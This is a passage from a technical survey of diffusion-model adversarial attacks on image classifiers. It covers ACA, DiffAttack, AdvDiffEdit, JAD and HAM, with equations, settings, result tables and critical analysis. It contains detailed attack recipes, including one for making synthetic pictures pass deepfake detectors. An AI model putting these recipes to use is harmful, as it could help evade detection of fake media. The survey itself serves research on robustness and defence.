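Step 2 of ACA requires the effect of each number in z_T on the classifier's loss. The chain rule gives it as a product with one factor for each denoising step:

∂L/∂z_T = ∂L/∂z_0 · ∂z_0/∂z_1 · ∂z_1/∂z_2 · … · ∂z_{T−1}/∂z_T

The first factor is easy to compute because it involves only the classifier and the decoder. Every other factor requires a backward pass through the diffusion network, which is much larger. For that pass, the software normally stores the intermediate results of every layer from the forward computation. With 50 denoising steps, it has to store 50 sets of these results, and guidance doubles the amount because the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it. Chen and colleagues report in the ACA paper that this exceeds the available memory.

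The attacker could instead discard the intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass, which saves memory but takes more time. DiffAttack inverts the image only part of the way, so its gradient passes through just 5 denoising steps and the computation fits on one consumer graphics card.

### The skip gradient

ACA replaces all the factors after the first with a single constant. Chen and colleagues derive it from the noising formula. Solved for the clean latent, the formula reads:

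z_0 = z_t / √a_t − √((1 − a_t) / a_t) · ε

If the noise ε stays fixed, the derivative of z_0 with respect to z_t is 1/√a_t. It grows with the noise level, up to the value of about 14.58 given earlier for z_T. The gradient then becomes:

∂L/∂z_T ≈ ρ · ∂L/∂z_0, with ρ = 1/√a_T

ACA still runs all 50 denoising steps to make the picture, but the backward computation skips them.

The weak point is the assumption that ε stays fixed. When the model denoises a latent, ε is the network's own prediction, which changes when the latent changes. The exact derivative of one unguided DDIM step has a term for each effect:

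∂z_{t−1}/∂z_t = √(a_{t−1} / a_t) + [√(1 − a_{t−1}) − √(a_{t−1}(1 − a_t) / a_t)] · ∂ε_θ/∂z_t

Dropping the second term at every step leaves a product of square roots that simplifies to 1/√a_T. The skip gradient is therefore the exact derivative of a sampler whose noise predictions don't depend on its input.

A simple case shows how much the missing term matters. Suppose the clean latent is one number drawn from a standard normal distribution. The best possible noise prediction is then √(1 − a_t) · z_t. For the step from a_t = 0.8 to a_{t−1} = 0.9, the first term is 1.061 and the second is −0.158 × 0.447 = −0.071, so the derivative is 0.990. Over the whole schedule, with small steps, the exact derivative stays close to 1, while the product of the first terms alone is 14.58. The network predicts most of a change in z_T as extra noise, which is then removed. Otherwise, a change of 0.1 in z_T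 would shift the clean latent by almost 1.5, more than the clean latent's typical size.

The error in size does not affect ACA, because step 3 divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values. This cancels the constant, as it would any other positive constant. ACA then takes the gradient at the clean latent and applies it to z_T, as if each number in z_T affected only the matching number in z_0, and in the same direction.

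That gives the correct sign in the one-number case, but a real latent has thousands of numbers that affect one another. Suppose that raising one number in z_T by 1 raises the matching number in z_0 by 1 and lowers a neighbouring number in z_0 by 0.8. If the loss grows by 1 per unit of the matching number and by 2 per unit of the neighbour, raising the number in z_T changes the loss by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. The skip gradient is positive, so ACA moves the number the wrong way.

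The SCA experiment described earlier suggests that this happens often. Random nudges, which account for such interactions, succeeded about twice as often as the skip gradient. A version that ignored the diffusion model's effect on the gradient did far worse than either. If that version used the gradient at the clean latent unchanged, it should have matched the skip gradient, because the constant cancels. So the versions may have differed in some other way, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

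The results on the surrogates fit the idea that a rough gradient weakens ACA. When ResNet-50 is the surrogate, it mislabels 88.3% of ACA's images and 96.3% of DiffAttack's. Both papers test on a standard set of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The other three surrogates in the ACA paper mislabel between 87.7% and 93.1% of the ACA images made with them. But DiffAttack also runs three times as many iterations and has no fixed limit, so one can't attribute the whole gap to the gradient.

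### Pixels outside the valid range

Nothing in the diffusion model forces the decoded pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, and changing z_T can push some of them outside. A hard clip would fix the picture, but its derivative is zero for every clipped pixel, so those pixels would contribute nothing to the next update. ACA uses a function ϱ that Chen and colleagues designed to be differentiable:

- for x < 0, ϱ(x) = tanh(1000x) / 10000
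- for x from 0 to 1, ϱ(x) = x
- for x > 1, ϱ(x) = tanh(1000(x − 1)) / 10001

The last line looks like a misprint. A slightly overexposed pixel with a value of 1.2 would become 0.0001, turning from white to black. Adding 10,000 to the numerator would fix this by keeping the result between 0.9999 and 1. The 10001 in the denominator suggests that Chen and colleagues meant to include it.

Even in the corrected form, the function differs little from a hard clip. Its slope is 0.1 just below 0 and falls to about 0.00002 at −0.005. That distance is little more than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Pixels further out of range have almost no influence on the gradient. The improvement Chen and colleagues observed may come more from giving the surrogate classifier valid images during the attack than from the smooth edges.

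### Why the attacks leave the prompt alone

Much image editing with diffusion models works by changing the prompt, and an attacker could optimize the prompt's embedding in the same way as the latent. The DiffAttack paper compares the two methods, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. For the prompt version, Chen and colleagues took the classifier's two most probable labels for each photograph. They used the first as the prompt while tuning the reconstruction, then replaced it with the second and optimized its embedding until the classifier predicted that second label.

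| Version | Accuracy of Inception-v3 | Average accuracy of ten other classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 80.5% | 90.2% | 57.8 |
| Changed prompt embedding | 13.4% | 80.1% | 58.8 |
| Changed latent | 13.9% | 65.4% | 62.3 |

Both versions fool the surrogate about equally well, but changing the latent lowers the other classifiers' accuracy by about 25 points, while changing the prompt lowers it by only about 10. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the prompt affecting the picture at a high level. This produces realistic results, as the lower FID suggests, but gives little control over particular regions.

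The comparison is somewhat unfair to the prompt version, which aimed at one specific wrong label and lacked DiffAttack's loss on cross-attention. In other experiments in the DiffAttack paper, removing the cross-attention loss from the latent version raised the other classifiers' average accuracy from 65.4% to 66.5%. Steering the latent version towards the second most probable label instead, with an attention loss adapted to that aim, raised it to 70.4%. Together these two differences might account for about 6 of the 15 points between the versions. The rest probably reflects a real advantage of the latent, though only for this surrogate.

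ACA relies on a fixed caption to preserve the picture's meaning. If the attack could change the embedding of "goldfinch", it could make the classifier output "robin" by having the generator draw a robin.

### Time and memory

Attacks through a diffusion model cost far more than pixel attacks. The DiffAttack paper measures several attacks on one 224-pixel image with an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

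| Attack | What it changes | Seconds | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Pixels | 0.2 | 302 MB |
| S²I-FGSM | Pixels, using many altered copies | 5.5 | 305 MB |
| NCF | Colours | 18.6 | 374 MB |
| DiffAttack | Latent | 29.9 | 14,083 MB |
| PerC-AL | Pixels, with a colour-distance penalty | 44.8 | 197 MB |

DiffAttack takes about 150 times as long as MI-FGSM and uses about 47 times as much memory. PerC-AL is even slower, but DiffAttack is the only attack in that comparison that needs 500 MB of memory or more.

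ACA takes 125.3 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre processor. Inversion and tuning the embeddings take 60 seconds, and the attack takes 65.3. Most of the time in both stages is spent running the diffusion model, since the attack makes 11 full denoising runs of 50 steps, counting the final one. Chen and colleagues estimate that faster samplers with a twentieth of the steps could cut the total to about 6 seconds. But DDIM inversion depends on small steps, so using fewer might make the reconstruction less accurate.

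These computing demands hardly matter to someone who wants to fool a classifier with a single picture, but they matter more for testing and defence. On the hardware given above, attacking 1,000 test photographs takes about 3 minutes with MI-FGSM, 8 hours with DiffAttack and 35 hours with ACA. Training a classifier on fresh adversarial examples, a common defence, would require far more than 1,000 images.

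### AdvDiffEdit: searching with only the final decision

*Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) introduced AdvDiffEdit. The attack needs only one bit of information per query, namely whether the classifier's top label for a picture is wrong, so it can work directly on a target that outputs only its decision.

AdvDiffEdit doesn't invert the photograph. It mixes random noise into the clean latent z_0 and lets the model denoise the result, an editing technique known as SDEdit. Different noise leads to a different edit, so the attack searches for noise whose edit fools the classifier. The edit strength, a fraction between 0 and 1, sets how far along the noising schedule the mixture lies. One pass works as follows:

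1. Draw a random noise array and mix it into z_0, at a strength of 0.3 on the first pass.
2. Compute the model's one-step estimate of the clean latent, decode it and query the classifier. If the label is still correct, draw new noise, up to 50 times.
3. When a label flips, refine the noise. Try small random changes to it, in both directions, and keep those that bring the estimated picture closer to the photograph while the label stays wrong.
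4. Denoise fully from the refined noise and query the classifier again. Stop if the label is wrong.

If the flip doesn't persist through full denoising, the next pass starts from the edited picture at a lower strength. If no noise array produces a flip, the next pass uses more noise and a lower guidance scale. The search takes up to five passes and about 1,000 queries per image.

The one-step estimate makes the search practical because each query needs one run of the diffusion network rather than a full denoising run. But the estimate differs from the final picture, especially at high noise, so a classifier may err on a blurry estimate and still recognize the finished image. Assuming that this difference shrinks as the strength falls, Wang and Cullina prove that a flip with enough margin survives full denoising, and that the required margin is no larger at lower strengths. The attack therefore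 looks for a flip at higher strengths and tries to preserve it at lower ones.

The random search needs a lot of noise to succeed. Wang and Cullina capped the edit strength at four levels and measured the success rate:

| Success rate | Capped at 0.3 | Capped at 0.4 | Capped at 0.5 | Capped at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without refinement | 5.6% | 35.5% | 75.4% | 97.3% |
| With refinement | 5.4% | 30.7% | 72.4% | 93.7% |

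DiffAttack succeeds after inverting only a quarter of the way. On Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, a strength of 0.6 gives the clean latent a weight of about 0.4 and the random noise about 0.92, so the model has to redraw much of the picture. Wang and Cullina say that gradient-based attacks succeed at low strengths by exploiting fine, imperceptible noise, while AdvDiffEdit changes the image's meaning. Such an edit may also change the correct label, which could count against AdvDiffEdit. The experiment has no baseline that regenerates each photograph once at a strength of 0.6 with unselected noise, so it doesn't show how many of the errors come from the search and how many from the redrawing alone.

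AdvDiffEdit's images score better than those of other decision-only attacks on some measures and worse on others. Wang and Cullina tested two that alter pixels, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA). After 1,000 queries, the average L2 distance from the original is 62.1 for AdvDiffEdit, 71.4 for HSJA and 79.6 for Boundary Attack. With 20,000 queries, HSJA reduces its distance to 10.9, whereas AdvDiffEdit stops at its first success. When HSJA gets 5,000 queries, AdvDiffEdit has a much better FID (68.2 against 115.0), meaning that its images as a group look more like natural photographs, but a worse LPIPS (0.144 against 0.043) because each image is further from its original.

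AdvDiffEdit uses no backward passes and takes 24.1 seconds per image on an A100. Wang and Cullina list 32.2 seconds for DiffAttack and 65.3 for ACA. The ACA figure matches the time the ACA paper gives for the attack phase alone. Inversion takes another 60 seconds, so AdvDiffEdit is probably about five times as fast as the complete ACA procedure.

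## Using attention maps to mislead the model and hold the layout

DiffAttack combines its classifier loss with two losses computed from Stable Diffusion's attention maps. Chen and colleagues designed the cross-attention loss to improve transfer and the self-attention loss to preserve the layout. In their ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, the self-attention loss helps modestly and the cross-attention loss hardly helps.

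### The full objective

DiffAttack looks for the noisy latent z_t that minimizes this sum:

L = 10 · L_attack + 10,000 · L_transfer + 100 · L_structure

- L_attack is the surrogate's cross-entropy for the correct label with a minus sign, so lowering it makes the classifier do worse.
- L_transfer is the variance of the cross-attention map for the class name.
- L_structure is the squared distance between the self-attention maps of the altered latent and those of an unaltered copy.

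The weights differ so much because the three quantities have different scales. If the cross-attention map has a standard deviation of 0.03, its variance is 0.0009, and flattening the map completely lowers L by 9. Lowering the probability of the correct label from 50% to 20% lowers L by about the same amount. Chen and colleagues chose the weights by experiment. Raising the first weight further brought almost no improvement, and they set the other two to balance transfer against image quality.

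The remaining settings are:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Sampler | DDIM with 20 steps, of which 5 are inverted |
| Guidance scale | 0 for inversion, 2.5 for denoising |
| Optimizer | AdamW with a learning rate of 0.01 |
| Iterations | 30 |
| Prompt | The name of the image's category |

Chen and colleagues note that the surrogate's prediction for the clean photograph can serve as the prompt instead of a human label.

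### Spreading the cross-attention

In each iteration, DiffAttack averages the cross-attention maps for the class name from all the denoising steps. It then changes the latent to reduce the averaged map's variance, which is zero when every region has the same weight.

If the goldfinch photograph is divided into four regions, with the bird in the first, the averaged map for "goldfinch" might be (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The mean is 0.25, and the variance is (0.45² + 3 × 0.15²) / 4 = 0.0675. The derivative of the variance is 0.225 for the bird's region and −0.075 for each of the others, so the loss pushes the bird's weight down three times as hard as it pushes each other weight up. At (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) the variance is 0.0075, and at (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) it is zero. The attacker can't set these weights directly. The gradient must pass back through the diffusion network to the latent, whose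 values also affect the other two losses.

The weights in this example add up to 1, but a token's weights across all regions need not, because the softmax makes the weights of all tokens add up to 1 at each region. The attack can therefore also reach zero variance with a map of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), by weakening the link between the word and the bird without strengthening the word's link to any other region. An average of several maps can also be flat when none of them is, for example if four maps each peak in a different region.

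Chen and colleagues justify the loss by treating the diffusion model as a second recognizer. Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge number of captioned images, and when it reconstructs a photograph, the attention map for a word closely matches the object it names. Their example is a picture of bananas and a pineapple, with a separate map for each fruit. Other researchers had already used such models to classify images and outline the objects in them. A latent that misleads both this recognizer and the surrogate might be more likely to mislead a third network.

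Chen and colleagues call the method an "implicit" ensemble attack. An ordinary ensemble attack optimizes against the outputs of several classifiers. DiffAttack uses only one classifier and disturbs attention maps inside the generator. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weakness, because a model built to generate images has no classification decision for the loss to target. A flat attention map also doesn't prove that the model has stopped recognizing the goldfinch, since it may still draw one well.

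### How much the cross-attention loss adds

Chen and colleagues used Inception-v3 as the surrogate to test the parts of the attack, and measured the average accuracy of ten other classifiers, where lower accuracy means better transfer.

| Version | Average accuracy of ten other classifiers |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 90.2% |
| Changed pixels, no diffusion model | 74.5% |
| Changed latent, no prompt | 70.0% |
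| Changed latent, with prompt | 66.5% |
| Changed latent, with prompt and cross-attention loss | 65.4% |

The cross-attention loss lowers accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. Adding the prompt lowers it by 3.5 points, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the prompt guiding the attack towards the object. DiffAttack achieves most of its transfer without either. Even without a prompt, the latent attack beats the pixel version, a standard attack that can change each colour value by at most 16 out of 255.

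The small average gain is also uneven. Adding the loss improves results by 3.6 points on VGG-19 and 2.0 on MobileNet-v2, which together account for half of the total improvement. Both are convolutional networks, as is the surrogate. ViT-B and the two Mixer models, which have other architectures, show no improvement. If the loss exploited something recognizers generally share, one would expect it to help at least as much on architectures unlike the surrogate's. But Chen and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, without error ranges, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

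The loss also weakens the attack in some cases. The surrogate's accuracy rises from 10.9% to 13.9%, probably because the optimizer has to satisfy another term. On four classifiers whose training included adversarial examples as a defence, average accuracy rises from 46.9% to 47.8%, and each of the four does slightly better against the version with the loss. In this experiment, the loss gives a small advantage against ordinary classifiers but none against defended ones.

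Another set of experiments replaces the cross-attention loss with a real second classifier. The averages below leave out the classifiers that the attacker optimized against.

| Surrogate | Second classifier | Accuracy with the cross-attention loss | Accuracy with the second classifier instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | CLIP | 38.2% | 37.3% |
| VGG-19 | Mixer-L/16 | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| VGG-19 | Swin-B | 37.8% | 27.6% |
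| VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | 40.1% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B | 38.1% | 24.0% |

Apart from CLIP, a second classifier improves transfer by 4 to 14 points over the attention loss, and FID changes by less than 2 points in every case. An attacker who wants transfer should therefore use a second classifier if one is available.

The result for CLIP is harder to interpret. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the categories, and Chen and colleagues liken using the cross-attention loss to attacking such a classifier. Replacing the loss with CLIP improves transfer by only 0.9 points, whereas adding CLIP to the pixel attack S²I-FGSM improves it by 7.6. The attention loss may already provide most of what CLIP would add, as the analogy suggests. Or the diffusion model may make DiffAttack's changes general enough that CLIP adds little. A version with neither CLIP nor the loss would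 help decide between these explanations, but the experiment doesn't include one for VGG-19.

Chen and colleagues stress that the loss needs no extra memory, since the diffusion model computes the attention maps anyway. This saving hardly matters in practice, because DiffAttack needs far more memory than a pixel attack.

### Holding the layout with self-attention

A self-attention map shows how strongly each region of the picture draws on every other region. DiffAttack keeps an unaltered copy of the inverted latent, denoises it alongside the altered one, and penalizes the squared difference between their self-attention maps at every step.

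Suppose the row for the goldfinch's wing has a weight of 0.6 for the wing itself, 0.3 for the head and 0.1 for the branch. If an altered latent changes the row to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the squared distance is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06. If the objective multiplies this distance by 100, the row adds 6 to it. The wing is now less closely related to the head and more closely related to the branch, as might happen if the bird's outline began to dissolve.

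The idea comes from earlier research on self-similarity, the pattern of which parts of an image resemble one another. Such patterns capture an image's structure and largely ignore its appearance. Chen and colleagues observed the same property in Stable Diffusion's self-attention maps. This property lets the attack change colours and textures while keeping the scene's layout. It also limits the protection, because the bird could in principle become another species in the same pose with little change to the maps.

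The constraint also compares the adversarial image with its reconstruction rather than directly with the photograph. If inversion has blurred a sign, the unaltered copy also produces a blurred sign, and the loss preserves the blur. DiffAttack therefore also needs null-text optimization.

The ablation for image quality, again with Inception-v3, gives the contribution of each measure:

| Inverted steps | Self-attention loss | Null-text optimization | FID | LPIPS |
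|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | No | 97.9 | 0.372 |
| 5 | No | No | 66.7 | 0.142 |
| 5 | Yes | No | 63.5 | 0.131 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | 62.3 | 0.126 |

At 5 inverted steps, the self-attention loss accounts for nearly three quarters of the 4.4-point improvement in FID, and null-text optimization accounts for the rest. The improvement in LPIPS divides in almost the same way. After the attacker limits the inversion depth, the adversarial images still have a higher FID than the original photographs, and the two techniques together remove about half of that difference. Chen and colleagues added the techniques in only one order, and null-text optimization might have had a larger effect if it had come first.

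Their description of the sample images doesn't quite match the theory. They say that limiting the inversion depth does much to preserve structure, while the self-attention loss improves texture. But a loss that captures structure and ignores appearance should help structure more than texture. Perhaps little structural damage remains at 5 steps, so the loss mainly corrects relations between neighbouring regions, which people see as texture.

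The findings of Hertz and colleagues suggest that disturbing cross-attention could also disturb the layout, but at these settings the effect is small. Adding the cross-attention loss makes the images slightly worse, raising FID from 61.6 to 62.3 and LPIPS from 0.125 to 0.126. Of the two losses, only the self-attention loss helps preserve the image, but later papers describe both as doing so. Alotaibi and Ahmed call them regularization terms that balance the attack's effectiveness against structure, and *IDATA* (2026), which introduces a newer diffusion attack, credits both with making DiffAttack less perceptible.

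### Restricting the attack to the object

DiffAttack still distorts some photographs badly. Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by using the cross-attention map as a mask, so that only the object would change. They divide the map by its highest value and enlarge it to the picture's size, which gives a soft mask that lets changes through in proportion to its value at each point. For a hard mask, they set values above 0.5 to 1 and all others to 0. Outside the mask, the original photograph's pixels replace the generated ones before the surrogate classifies the result.

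In the four-region example, the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) become a soft mask of (1, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14) or a hard mask of (1, 0, 0, 0). The method requires an uneven map because, after the cross-attention loss has flattened the weights to 0.25 each, dividing by the highest value gives a mask of 1 everywhere, so no region is protected.

Chen and colleagues tested a soft mask and two hard masks, which differ in how they enlarge the map:

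| Mask | Average accuracy of ten other classifiers | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 62.3 | 0.126 |
| Hard, nearest-neighbour enlargement | 74.2% | 59.1 | 0.064 |
| Hard, smooth enlargement | 73.3% | 59.3 | 0.065 |
| Soft, smooth enlargement | 76.5% | 58.8 | 0.064 |

All three masks bring the images much closer to the originals. In one photograph, a mask better preserves the lettering on a hot-air balloon, although the hard masks tend to leave blocky artifacts. Chen and colleagues report little success with the masks because transfer drops so much. They suspect that leaving the background alone weakens the attack because classifiers also use the background to recognize objects.

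That may be true, but the masks also reduce the total amount of change, which would weaken the attack regardless of where the remaining changes are. Comparing a masked attack with an unmasked one that changes the picture by the same amount, for example by using a lower learning rate, could separate the two effects.

The trial also looks less like a failure if image quality matters as much as transfer. With the better hard mask, the attack keeps about two thirds of its effect on the other classifiers and halves its LPIPS. The masked attack transfers about as well as the pixel attack DI-FGSM, which lowers average accuracy to 73.2% but has twice the LPIPS, at 0.131.

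### Naming several classes in the prompt

Another trial aimed to improve transfer by steering the image towards labels that the surrogate already ranked highly. For the goldfinch, the prompt might list "goldfinch" followed by the surrogate's next four most probable labels. The attack tries to lower the probability of the first label and raise those of the others. An additional loss, with a weight of 100, weakens the attention map for the first name and strengthens the maps for the rest.

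| Names in the prompt | Accuracy of Inception-v3 | Average accuracy of ten other classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9% | 65.4% | 62.3 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 70.4% | 60.9 |
| 5 | 5.9% | 69.1% | 62.8 |

With more names, the attack fools the surrogate more often but transfers less well. Chen and colleagues think that requiring particular wrong labels restricts the attack's search too much. Any wrong label will do when there is one name, but with five, the classifier loss is lowest when the four wrong labels share the probability equally, which is a much more specific requirement.

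The pattern also looks like ordinary overfitting. The list of plausible mistakes comes from Inception-v3, and another network may confuse a goldfinch with different birds. Because the trial changes the prompt, classifier loss and attention loss together, it can't show which one causes the drop.

### JAD: attention maps from classifiers

*Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes attention maps from image classifiers instead of from the generator. Its attack, JAD (Joint Attention Distillation), is designed to transfer between convolutional networks, which are good at capturing local texture, and vision transformers, which relate distant parts of a picture. The hypothesis is that both kinds of model are sensitive to some of the same regions, so JAD trains a generator to concentrate its changes there.

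The preparation uses one classifier of each kind, VGG and ViT:

1. Attack the training photographs with two standard pixel attacks, PGD and MI-FGSM, once against each classifier. This gives pairs of clean and adversarial images.
2. Compute attention maps for both classifiers. For VGG, a method called Grad-CAM uses gradients to mark the regions that contribute most to the prediction. ViT has attention layers, so its own weights provide the map.
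3. Scale the maps to values from 0 to 1 and average those from different layers of the same classifier, with more weight on deeper layers. With three layers, the weights would be 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.
4. Combine the two resulting maps, weighting each by its average intensity.

The joint map then guides the training of a latent diffusion model that turns clean latents into adversarial ones. To attack a new photograph, JAD encodes it, runs the trained model once and decodes the result. This requires neither a surrogate nor the 30 iterations that DiffAttack runs on every image. JAD limits the L2 norm of the change to the latent. Li and colleagues also define the attacker's problem with an Lp limit on the change to the pixels, but the latent limit alone doesn't guarantee that the pixel limit is met.

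Step 4 doesn't quite find the regions that matter to both classifiers. Suppose the average intensities are 0.2 for VGG and 0.3 for ViT, so the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. A region with a value of 1.0 for VGG and 0.2 for ViT gets a joint value of 0.52. A region with 0.5 for both gets only 0.50, although it is the better example of a shared weakness. Multiplying the two values would reverse the order, giving 0.20 for the first region and 0.25 for the second. The weighting also favours the more spread-out map, because the maps already run from 0 to 1 and a high average mostly means that a map has high values across much of the picture.

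Li and colleagues report that JAD transfers better between the two kinds of network than earlier attacks, and has higher success rates on ImageNet and two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compare JAD in particular with CDMA, an earlier attack that also trains a diffusion model to produce adversarial images in one pass. CDMA did worse when the target's architecture differed from that of the surrogate used in training. The comparison supports JAD as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of the attention maps, because JAD also trains on adversarial examples made against two kinds of classifier, which might improve transfer even without a map.

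JAD's focus on important regions doesn't necessarily contradict DiffAttack's mask trial, in which restricting changes to the object made transfer worse. The mask discarded or scaled down every change outside the object, while JAD uses its map only to guide training. DiffAttack's mask also covers whatever Stable Diffusion associates with the class name, whereas a classifier's map can include parts of the background that influence its decision.

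## Choosing which latents to change

ACA changes the initial noise z_T, and DiffAttack changes the latent a quarter of the way through the noising schedule. Both then let the diffusion model denoise the result without further intervention. Researchers have since tried changing a latent only one or two steps from the clean image, twelve latents in succession, the clean latent with no denoising, and only the coarse structure of a deeper latent. Their experiments also give some idea of how much the denoising steps contribute.

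### What a change can alter and how it drifts

Denoising settles the layout before the detail, so an early change can turn the goldfinch's head, while a late one can alter the texture of its feathers but hardly its pose. Consistent with this, *IDATA* split latents from different depths into a coarse part and a fine part, and regenerated the picture from each part alone. The coarse part preserved the object's shape at every depth. The fine part held local textures, which quickly lost their meaning as the depth increased, so an attacker who changes the fine part of a deep latent is mostly changing noise.

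An early change also has more steps to grow, much as inversion errors build up. If each step enlarged the change by 10%, a change of 0.1 would grow to 0.13 after 3 steps and 0.31 after 12.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, measured this drift by comparing the network's noise predictions with and without an attack. When the attack changed a single latent, the difference between the predictions grew until the last denoising step. Wang and colleagues conclude that the drift harms both image quality and transfer. The measurement alone doesn't establish that, because a successful attack has to change the final image, which requires some divergence. They also compare the predictions by their inner product, which depends on the predictions' magnitudes as well as their directions.

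### One latent near the end of denoising

Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization*, keep the single latent but choose one close to the clean image. Their targets are deepfake detectors, classifiers that label a picture as real or synthetic. The attack takes a synthetic picture and tries to obtain the label "real":

1. Qwen, a language model that accepts images, describes the picture, and the description becomes the prompt.
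2. DDIM inversion takes the picture back 1 or 2 steps out of 20. The attack changes only the latent it reaches there.
3. The attacker adds a small change δ to this latent, denoises it at a guidance scale of 1 and decodes the result.
4. Random flips, crops, rotations and dropped colour channels vary the decoded picture. The attacker adds up the losses of several surrogate detectors, together with a penalty on the distance from the original picture.
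5. A gradient step with momentum updates δ, and clipping keeps it within a limit. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.

The limit starts at 0.05 and rises gradually to at most 0.3, so pictures that are easy to attack change less. Pei and colleagues' framework treats the generator as a fixed function from a latent to a picture, so they can freely add standard transfer techniques such as those in steps 4 and 5.

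The framework has no attention losses because Pei and colleagues want it to work on tasks where the diffusion model can't identify the features the classifier relies on. The model can match the word "goldfinch" to part of an image, but it has no comparable way to locate what makes a face synthetic. Leaving out the cross-attention loss probably makes little difference anyway, since it hardly improved DiffAttack's transfer.

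With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target, the attack succeeded on 100% of images with an SSIM of 0.781. A traditional pixel attack with a limit of 8/255 had a similar SSIM of 0.788 but succeeded on only 15.4%. Doubling the limit raised the success rate to 43.4% but lowered the SSIM to 0.603. The framework also won a 2025 contest against 12 other teams, with a score of 2,740 to the runner-up's 2,709. The organizers calculated each score by adding a picture's SSIM once for every detector it fooled.

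These results don't show whether the choice of latent mattered, because Pei and colleagues don't compare different depths. They also report no reconstruction baseline, which is a more serious gap here than for ordinary classifiers. A detector may rely on faint traces left by the generator that made the picture, and just encoding and decoding the picture with Stable Diffusion could erase them. Some of the images counted in the 100% might therefore have fooled the detector without an attack. The attack can't accidentally make the label "real" correct, though, because a regenerated picture is synthetic whatever it shows.

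### Twelve latents in succession

HAM, the attack that Wang and colleagues propose in response to drift, changes the latent at every denoising step from its starting point onwards. It inverts the photograph without a prompt on a schedule of 30 steps, starts 12 steps from the clean latent, and saves the unattacked latents z*_t along the way. At each of the 12 levels it then does the following:

1. Denoise the current latent z_t all the way to a picture, classify it, and compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to z_t.
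2. Add this gradient to 0.9 times the running total from earlier levels, and remove the part of the result that points along the predicted noise.
3. Move every number in z_t up or down by s_t, according to the sign of the result.
4. Realign the altered latent with the saved one, so that each channel has the same mean and standard deviation in both.
5. Take one real denoising step to reach the next level.

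The output is the decoded picture after the last level. The step size s_t starts at 0.035 and shrinks in proportion to √(1 − a_t), the weight of the noise in the latent. If 1 − a_t falls to a quarter of its starting value, the step halves to 0.0175. The step shrinks because a change of the same size would be more visible in the later latents.

The realignment in step 4 replaces the altered latent ẑ_t with

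μ(z*_t) + σ(z*_t) · (ẑ_t − μ(ẑ_t)) / σ(ẑ_t)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of one channel. Suppose a channel of the saved latent holds (−1, 1, −1, 1), with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the attack turns it into (−0.8, 1.4, −0.8, 1.4), the mean becomes 0.3 and the standard deviation 1.1, and realignment restores the original numbers exactly. But if the attack turns it into (−1, 1, 1, −1), the two statistics don't change and realignment does nothing, although half the numbers have changed sign. The formula therefore corrects shifts in overall brightness or contrast within a channel, but not a rearrangement of its contents. Wang and colleagues describe it as returning the latent to the data manifold, the set of latents that noised natural images could produce. Two statistics per channel can't guarantee that.

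The projection in step 2 has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues treat the predicted noise as the direction that leads off the manifold, and remove the gradient's component in that direction because denoising would undo such a change. Step 3 then keeps only the signs of the result, which can bring the component back. For example, if the predicted noise is (1, 2), the array (2, −1) is perpendicular to it, but the array of signs (1, −1) is not. According to the paper's own theorem, the gradient already has very little of this component, in which case removing it would hardly matter.

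HAM skips cross-attention and passes the image through each self-attention layer twice instead of using a prompt. Wang and colleagues argue that an ambiguous prompt can change the image in ways that conflict with its content.

HAM transfers better than DiffAttack from all four surrogates they tested. The table gives the average success rate on the nine classifiers other than the surrogate:

| Surrogate | HAM | DiffAttack | ACA |
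|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.6% | 60.4% | 63.9% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 67.6% | 59.4% | 61.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 56.1% | 34.5% | 62.3% |
| Swin-B | 63.4% | 59.7% | 63.2% |

The 10–20% improvement in transfer claimed in the abstract is relative. With ResNet-50, for example, HAM's rate is 10% higher than DiffAttack's in relative terms, but only 6 percentage points higher. ACA clearly beats HAM with Inception-v3 and nearly equals it with Swin-B, but its images are much further from the originals, with an LPIPS above 0.7 compared with about 0.2 for HAM. HAM takes 21.6 seconds per image, compared with 29.9 for DiffAttack. Its 12 gradients require 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 denoising steps, whereas DiffAttack's 30 iterations of 5 steps require 150.

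The ablation doesn't test the paper's main idea, which is to change several latents instead of one. It starts from a version that already changes several latents and uses ordinary prompt guidance. Replacing that guidance with doubled self-attention lowers the FID from 69.7 to 62.9 but doesn't improve transfer. Adding the projected momentum then improves transfer, and adding the realignment improves both transfer and FID. No version changes only one latent while keeping everything else the same, so HAM's advantage over DiffAttack could come from momentum, greater depth or the lack of a prompt instead of the number of latents.

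Other attacks also intervene repeatedly. APA, covered in the next section, combines gradients from several denoising steps. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) describes an attack that updates successive latents using the target classifier's output probabilities, so it doesn't need the classifier's gradients.

### The autoencoder without the diffusion steps

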